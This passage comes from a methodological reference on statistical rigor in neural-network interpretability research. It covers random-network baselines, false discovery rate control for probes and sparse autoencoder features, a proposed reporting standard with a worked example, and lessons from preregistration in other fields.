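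Many of the tests were significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of only 0.11 with 300 reviews. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they say a correction would remove these findings. But they also trained a probe on each layer, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out reviews. A correction would not remove that result, because it isn't due to chance. A random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "terrible" tend to be negative.

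Méloux and colleagues therefore argue that correcting for multiple comparisons, the remedy from the dead salmon study, is only a start. They distinguish four problems: noise and missing corrections, explanations too simple to fit the network, several explanations that fit equally well, and measurements that don't match the claim. They consider the third the most fundamental. The example of BERT with random weights combines the first and fourth.

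Their smallest example has two components, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is 1 when either of them is 1. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the network perfectly, like the two interchangeable heads in the first section. They are the same size, so preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them. Forcing A to 1 makes the network always output 1, but the circuit with only B still copies the input. Only a circuit with both components matches the network under every such intervention. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding them is the hard part in a large network.

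### Testing against random networks

For the easier problems, an appendix to the same paper describes a test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B networks with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

When a trained network is compared with 20 random networks, it has to beat them all to reach a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048. Méloux and colleagues say that no "dead salmons" (apparent findings that also turn up in random networks) can remain when the test re-randomises all the weights. That is slightly too strong, since a new random network would still pass about once in 21 tries.

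They applied it to probes in BERT, using 20 random copies:

- **Sentiment, 1,000 sentences:** every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. The gap did grow in later layers.
- **Parts of speech, 500 sentences:** only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than when measured against a simple guessing baseline.

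A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M encodes the locations of places. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the transformer blocks. The word vectors alone predicted latitude and longitude far better than guessing, so much of the "world map" was there before the model did any processing. The trained model's last layers still predicted location better than the randomised versions, by about 25 standard deviations.

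Testing every layer separately brings back the multiple-comparisons problem. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires p-values below 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 random networks. The test that found no sentiment in BERT beyond the random baseline used only 20 random copies, so it had little power and its null result is weaker evidence than it seems. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network needs fewer random networks, because it is a single test that still accounts for the choice of layer.

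SAEs have the same problem as probes. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers also produce features that look interpretable. This is probably because text itself has structure. If activations differ from word to word, an SAE can learn a feature that fires on one word or a group of related words, and a person or a language model can easily describe it. An interpretable feature is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything. The useful figure is how much better the trained network's features score than a random network's.

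### What a random network rules out

If a probe scores clearly higher on a trained network than on random ones, training contributed to the result. The network may still not use the information, and the probe may be responding to something that accompanies sentiment rather than to sentiment itself. If the trained network does no better, the information may still be present and in use. A random network preserves much of its input, so it is a poor substitute for a network with no information. The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises, as it does in the randomisation tests for saliency maps.

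Different comparisons answer different questions:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Is there any association at all? |
| All weights random | Did training contribute to it? |
| Trained word vectors, random blocks | Do the later layers add anything? |
| Activations rotated at random | Are individual neurons special? |
| Earlier training checkpoint | When did it appear? |

The rotation suits claims about single neurons because it mixes the neurons together while leaving the overall geometry intact. It would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, which can undo it.

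A null model can also differ from the real case in ways irrelevant to the question. Mahale found that real circuits were more stable than random ones of equal size. Pooling circuits of all sizes made the real ones seem less stable, with statements based on them disagreeing 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits. This happened because random circuits with at least 1,000 edges touch nearly every component and all produce the same statement.

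A random network is often of little use for testing claims about which heads matter, because it can't do the task and so has no performance for ablation to reduce. Randomly chosen heads in the trained network, as in Huang's study, make a better comparison.

### Methods that control false discoveries

The null hypothesis in an ordinary significance test is that an effect is exactly zero. Burns and colleagues point out that this is the wrong hypothesis to test for a neural network, because changing almost any input changes the output at least slightly. The same applies to ablation, so with enough prompts, all 144 heads would probably have significant effects after any correction for multiple comparisons, including heads whose effects are negligible.

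They instead test whether the model's output is unusually high compared with its output when a plausible alternative replaces the feature. For a word in a review, another language model generates the alternatives. Their first method draws many replacements for each feature, computes a p-value from how often the output is at least as high as the original, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg. Their second, faster method draws only one replacement per feature. If a feature doesn't matter, replacing it is as likely to raise the output as to lower it, so the number of large increases estimates the number of false positives among the large decreases. If the output falls by more than some threshold for 40 features and rises by more than that for 3, the estimated FDR is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%. The method uses the smallest threshold at which the estimated FDR meets the target.

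In simulations with a target of 20%, the measured FDR was at most 21.2%. The methods found between 60% and 98% of the important features for a neural network, but almost none for a model with sharp thresholds and correlated inputs. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the replacements. In a photograph of an airship, the method selected a patch of empty sky because the software had replaced it with something unrealistic and the model's confidence fell from 97% to 81%.

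Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a related method, knockoffs, to SAE features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the label. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, trained a classifier to predict sentiment from these features and their knockoffs, and kept the features with much larger weights than their knockoffs. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, this left 129 features.

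Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The test doesn't show that the 75% are noise, because a feature can also fail it when there are too few data or when another feature carries the same information. The FDR guarantee is also doubtful, because it requires knockoffs that match the distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE features are zero on many inputs. The results come from one random seed.

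The paper also contains a small example of circular analysis. It reports that the selected features had statistics 5.4 times as large as the others and presents this as evidence of real signal, but the method selected those features because their statistics were large. Picking the top quarter of normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

Other recent work uses simpler corrections. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to one concept in models of tabular data. It compares each neuron with other neurons and each concept with other concepts, then combines the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction. Because neurons are compared with each other, a concept that many neurons encode equally well might go undetected. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to 18 tests, from three kinds of intervention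 in six models, and 14 remain significant at the 5% level. A correction accounts only for the tests included in it, so readers also need to know how the researchers chose which components to test.

Controlling false discoveries about one quantity does not control them for another. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg to select SAE features whose activations were associated with a model's answers, then intervened on those features with separate prompts. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this example after the main analysis.

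In the wider results, among single-feature ablations that had any effect, predictions based on association got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, while predictions from the model's gradients got it right in 91% to 97%. A list of features with a 5% false discovery rate for association can therefore consist largely of features that, when ablated, have little effect or the opposite of the predicted effect.

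## A standard for reporting uncertainty

To judge most of the errors described so far, a reader needs a few facts that papers often leave out, such as how many templates the prompts came from or how many heads the researcher searched. Barez and colleagues say the field still needs established reporting practices. The standard below is this reference's proposal, and no journal or conference has adopted it.

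### Six items for every number

Each number that supports a main claim should come with:

1. Its estimand: the population of inputs, the intervention or classifier, the metric and the summary (such as a mean).
2. The unit of sampling, such as a template or a document, and the number of independent units.
3. An interval, the method that produced it and the sources of variation it covers.
4. The number of things searched, including any layers, metrics and prompt sets that the researcher tried and dropped, and whether the search and the estimate share data.
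5. A null-model value, which is the result of the same procedure when the claimed structure is absent.
6. The result under at least one reasonable alternative to each main setting.

The estimand has to include the intervention because the result can depend heavily on it. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it. In both networks, Asiaee replaced some hidden units' values with their values on another image, then measured how often the two networks still gave the same answer. They agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 56% of the time when that chance was 50%.

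Some measurements need extra items:

| Measurement | Also report |
|---|---|
| Patching effect | Direction of the patch; replacement value; effect in the metric's own units; how the study averages any ratio |
| Attribution score | Baseline; exact effects for a random sample of components; ranking with twice the steps or a new seed |
| Circuit | Size and selection rule; overlap between resamples at a fixed size, with its chance value; how often each edge appears; faithfulness of exactly the edges listed |
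| Probe | How the split keeps related items together; class balance; score of a text-only classifier with the same training data; rule for choosing the layer |
| Timescale | Length of the series; which mean the researcher subtracts; threshold or fitted curve; the estimate from simulated data with the fitted timescale |
| SAE feature | Share of retrained SAEs that contain the feature, and the similarity cutoff; number of texts behind an explanation score, and the judge; scores for features from a random network |

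The closest existing proposal is in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, where Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report uncertainty, null models, the scope of the claim, and every explanation that fits equally well instead of just one. Asiaee's four-item checklist covers the estimand, the interval, the sampling method and corrections for searching, but not null models.

Many papers already include answers to a conference checklist, which is reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) and, almost word for word, in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). The checklist covers whether the main experiments have error bars, what variation the bars capture, how the researchers calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. A paper can meet these requirements by reporting a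 narrow interval for the best of 144 heads, because the error-bar guidelines don't cover the search that selected that head.

### Advice from language-model testing

Researchers who test language models have more detailed advice on intervals. Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score, along with the numbers of questions and clusters. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question, because variation in difficulty partly cancels out. The same applies when comparing two attention heads patched on the same prompts.

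*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* disagrees with Miller about small samples. In its simulations, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal distribution covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. It recommends the Wilson interval, which suits proportions, or a Bayesian interval. When the questions were few and clustered, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage. The disagreement matters less for patching effects averaged over 20 or more templates, where a t interval on the template means, the usual small-sample correction, is a reasonable default.

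*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well researchers can plan for clustering. The score on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary intervals hardly widened, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

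Qiu corrected the ordinary interval by estimating the intraclass correlation from separate pilot data and widening the interval by the square root of the design effect. The corrected intervals had coverage of 93% to 98% on the concentrated designs. The correlation has to come from similar material, because it was 0.74 for the maths templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository.

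### The 0.8 bar for circuits

In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Their own circuits averaged 0.56. They ask researchers whose circuits fall short of the threshold to add a caveat.

An index of 0.8 means that two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges. If they have fewer than nine edges each, they can reach 0.8 only if they are identical. In the earlier example of a three-edge circuit, two edges were certain and the third was either C, with a 61% chance, or D, with a 39% chance. The mean index between studies is then 0.76, which fails because it is below 0.8. If a 30-edge circuit had the same uncertainty about its last edge and its other 29 edges never changed, the mean would be 0.97.

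Differences in size also matter, as they did in Mahale's study. Two circuits of 10 and 13 edges fail even if the larger contains the smaller. But two random circuits that each contain 89% of a network's edges would score 0.8 on average.

The index also counts a trivial edge as much as a vital one, a limitation that Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy is to weight edges by their effects, dividing the total effect of the shared edges by the total effect of the edges in either circuit. Here are two invented pairs of circuits:

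| Shared edges | Edges unique to each circuit | Jaccard index | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with an effect of 1.0 | 5 with an effect of 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 19 with an effect of 0.05 | 1 with an effect of 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

The first pair does not meet the standard, even though its circuits match in every important respect, but the second pair does, although each circuit lacks the other's main edge.

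The bar also depends on the amount of data. With about 3,500 prompts, the three-edge circuit would have a mean index of 0.95. Running more than 100 resamples makes the calculation of the index more precise but adds no information about new prompts. The bar does not account for the choice of metric or replacement value.

Under the proposed standard, researchers would therefore report circuit overlap at a fixed size and how often each edge appears, without applying a pass mark. For the small example, the edge frequencies (A 100%, B 100%, C 61%, D 39%) are more useful than the overlap of 0.76.

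### A worked report

In this invented study, a researcher patches each of a model's 144 heads on 50 two-name prompts, five from each of ten templates. Head 6 of layer 9 has the largest effect: patching it lowers the correct name's lead over the other name by 1.12 logits. The winner's curse probably inflates that estimate, so the researcher needs to measure the effect again on new prompts, and wants a 95% interval of about ±0.15 logits.

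The search data also serve as a pilot. For this head, the variance of the effects is about 0.05 between templates and 0.20 within them. With G templates and V prompts per template,

half-width = t · √[(0.05 + 0.20/V)/G]

where t is the small-sample multiplier, about 2.1 here. Five prompts per template and 18 templates give ±0.149. Qiu's predictions from single pilots were off by up to 16%, so the researcher allows a margin and writes 20 templates, for 100 prompts in all. With 20 prompts from each of five templates, the same 100 prompts would give ±0.30.

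Five prompts per template is also close to the most efficient design if writing a template takes as much effort as adding six prompts. The best V is the square root of the product of the effort ratio and the variance ratio, or √(6 × 0.20/0.05) = 4.9.

On the first new prompt, patching lowers the lead from 3.4 to 2.9, an effect of 0.5. The other four prompts from that template give 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7, so the template's mean is 1.10. The 20 template means are:

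1.10, 0.72, 0.94, 1.36, 0.58, 1.02, 0.88, 1.24, 0.66, 0.96, 1.48, 0.80, 1.06, 0.38, 0.90, 1.18, 0.84, 1.30, 0.70, 1.10

Their mean is 0.96 and their standard deviation 0.278, so the standard error is 0.278/√20, or 0.062. Multiplying by 2.09 gives ±0.13. Treating the 100 effects as independent would have given about ±0.10. The average gap between clean and corrupted prompts is 6.0 logits, so the ratio of means is 0.16.

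For a null value, the researcher patches 20 other heads chosen at random. For sensitivity, the researcher reverses the direction of the patch, tries an average activation, and tries corrupted prompts with unrelated names. The published result reads:

> Replacing the output of head 6 in layer 9 with its value from a name-swapped prompt lowers the correct name's lead by 0.96 logits (95% t interval 0.83 to 1.09; 20 templates, 5 prompts each), or 16% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts. Of the 144 heads, this one had the largest effect on 50 prompts from ten other templates. On the 100 prompts from the 20 templates, 20 random heads have an average effect of 0.03 logits and a maximum of 0.24. Patching the head's clean output into the name-swapped prompt instead has an effect of 1.21 logits. Replacing its output in the clean prompt with an average activation has an effect of 0.90 logits,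 and replacing it with the value from a prompt with unrelated names has an effect of 0.61.

The first sentence would be enough for an abstract. The last sentence shows that the choice of corruption matters more than sampling error, since 0.61 is well outside the interval. The interval also rests on the assumption that the templates are a random sample of those the researcher could have written, which is optimistic if they resemble one another.

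### Forward passes and sample sizes

Most of the compute goes into the search:

| Step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Search: 144 heads on 50 prompts, plus clean and corrupted runs | 7,300 |
| Chosen head on 100 new prompts, plus clean and corrupted runs | 300 |
| 20 random heads on the new prompts | 2,000 |
| Three alternative settings | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The steps after the search add 37% to the compute it requires. Changing the metric or running a bootstrap adds no passes, because both reuse the stored outputs. A search over edges takes far more compute. Scoring every edge in GPT-2 small exactly on 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million passes, so the practical choice is to use approximate scores and check a random sample of them.

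Comparing two heads requires a different calculation. Miller's sample-size formula, applied to templates, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ω²/δ²

for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, where ω² is the variance of the difference between the two heads' template means. To detect a difference of 0.15 logits with ω = 0.2, the study needs about 14 templates, or 16 with a small-sample correction. If the researcher measured the heads on separate templates, and each head's means had a variance of 0.08, it would need about 56 templates for each head.

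A researcher who doesn't want to fix the sample size in advance can use Asiaee's intervals, which remain valid however often the results are checked. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, 102 sampled tests were enough to establish that the circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average, and 357 were enough for 95%. A simpler method that ignores the observed variance needed 1,875 tests for the 90% claim. These figures apply to the mean of recovery scores clipped between 0 and 1, which is a different estimand from the unclipped mean.

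### Did reporting rules change other fields?

Brain imaging has had reporting guidelines since 2008, when Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues published a checklist in *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*. *The Reporting of Observational Clinical Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies* later checked 100 studies against 83 items adapted from that checklist and still found gaps. In 2016 a committee of brain-imaging researchers published broader recommendations, known as COBIDAS. *Can We Standardize Clinical Functional Neuroimaging Procedures?* lists the seven areas they cover, from experimental design to data sharing.

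Reporting now looks better. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* cites a review of 160 fMRI papers in which 85% clearly described the study design, 77% the correction for head movement and 80% the alignment of scans to a standard brain. Without the same figures for earlier papers, these percentages don't show that the guidelines caused the improvement. The improvement also isn't universal. *Quality and denoising in real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* reviewed 128 studies and concluded that many of their methods probably went unreported.

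Psychologists have relied more on preregistration, in which researchers commit publicly to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. One reason was a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. According to *Comparing dream to reality*, 97 of the originals had significant results, but only 36 of the repeats did. *Study preregistration* cites three comparisons of how often psychology papers reported significant results for their hypotheses:

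| Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|
| 44% | 96% |
| 48% | 66% |
| 64% | 79% |

The largest difference comes from Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. *Practical routes to preregistration* says that over 300 journals have adopted it since 2013. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers and no less novel or creative. The papers' authors chose their format, however, and may have used preregistration for riskier hypotheses. The comparisons fit the view that preregistration reduces selective reporting, but they can't show by how much.

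Researchers don't always follow their preregistered plans. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* cites a study of 16 preregistered papers that often departed from their plans, and points out that strictly following a flawed plan can also produce invalid statistics. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 plans written on a structured form with 53 written on a looser one. The structured form left less room for later choices, though neither form removed it all, which supports using a fixed list of items like the one proposed here. Preregistration can also remain rare when it isn't required. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* estimated that about 2% of papers from 2011 to 2022 were preregistered.

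*Reproducibility* (2025) recommends preregistration, which AI conferences did not require at the time, but notes that it can lengthen projects and add stress. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a form that includes details of pilot tests, such as how many prompts the researcher tried. In a demonstration with 2,430 versions of one experiment, a well-known human bias was strong in some versions, absent in others and reversed in others.

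Some studies of neural networks already go further. For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a program kept certain test sets locked until the researchers had committed their plan, and each was opened only once. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests registering an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. An interpretability researcher could do this by registering the procedure for finding an attention head, since the head's position won't carry over to a new model.

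### Objections

For large models, the compute needed for reruns is a real limit on anything that requires retraining. A lab with enough compute to train only one SAE should report that it used one seed, so that readers know the interval doesn't cover variation between seeds. The other items take less compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues) notes that several null models, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer, take one forward pass or less. The human labour required is falling too. In *Mechanist* (2026), AI systems designed and ran experiments to test claims from 16 recent interpretability papers, without access to the papers. But as Vaccaro points out, easier reruns also make it easier to try many versions and report the best one, so reporting the number of things searched becomes more important.

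Thresholds give researchers an incentive to game them. For example, a researcher could pass the 0.8 threshold by adding stable but unimportant edges to a circuit. Leaving out thresholds removes that incentive, but researchers can still game their results in other ways. They can narrow the interval by defining the estimand as the average over 15 particular templates, and a weak null model can make a result look more impressive. The standard can't prevent either choice, but it lets readers see both.

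If the goal is to stop a model from making some error, it is reasonable to judge a method by whether the errors stop. The success rate is still an estimate, so it needs an interval. If steering corrects 18 of 20 errors, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. The rate also needs a null value for comparison. In the medical study described earlier, changing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than changing the hazard concepts did. Evidence about the mechanism is necessary only if the paper makes a claim about it.

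The full standard would slow exploratory work, where most ideas fail and a researcher may look at dozens of plots in a day. Méloux and colleagues exempt such work from their framework, but a complete exemption seems too generous because readers often cite exploratory findings as established results.

### A lighter tier for exploratory findings

A researcher reporting an exploratory finding would need only to put the word "exploratory" next to the claim, describe the estimand in plain words, and give the number of prompts and templates and a rough count of what they looked at. If they estimated the effect on the same data they used to find it, they should say that too. Intervals, null values and alternative settings would be optional. To drop the label, the researcher would have to measure the effect again on new units and report all six items.

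In the worked example, the researcher could have stopped after the search and written:

> In an exploratory search of 144 heads, head 6 in layer 9 had the largest average effect on the lead for the correct name (1.12 logits, on 50 prompts from ten templates). This estimate comes from the same prompts used to select the head, so it is probably too high.
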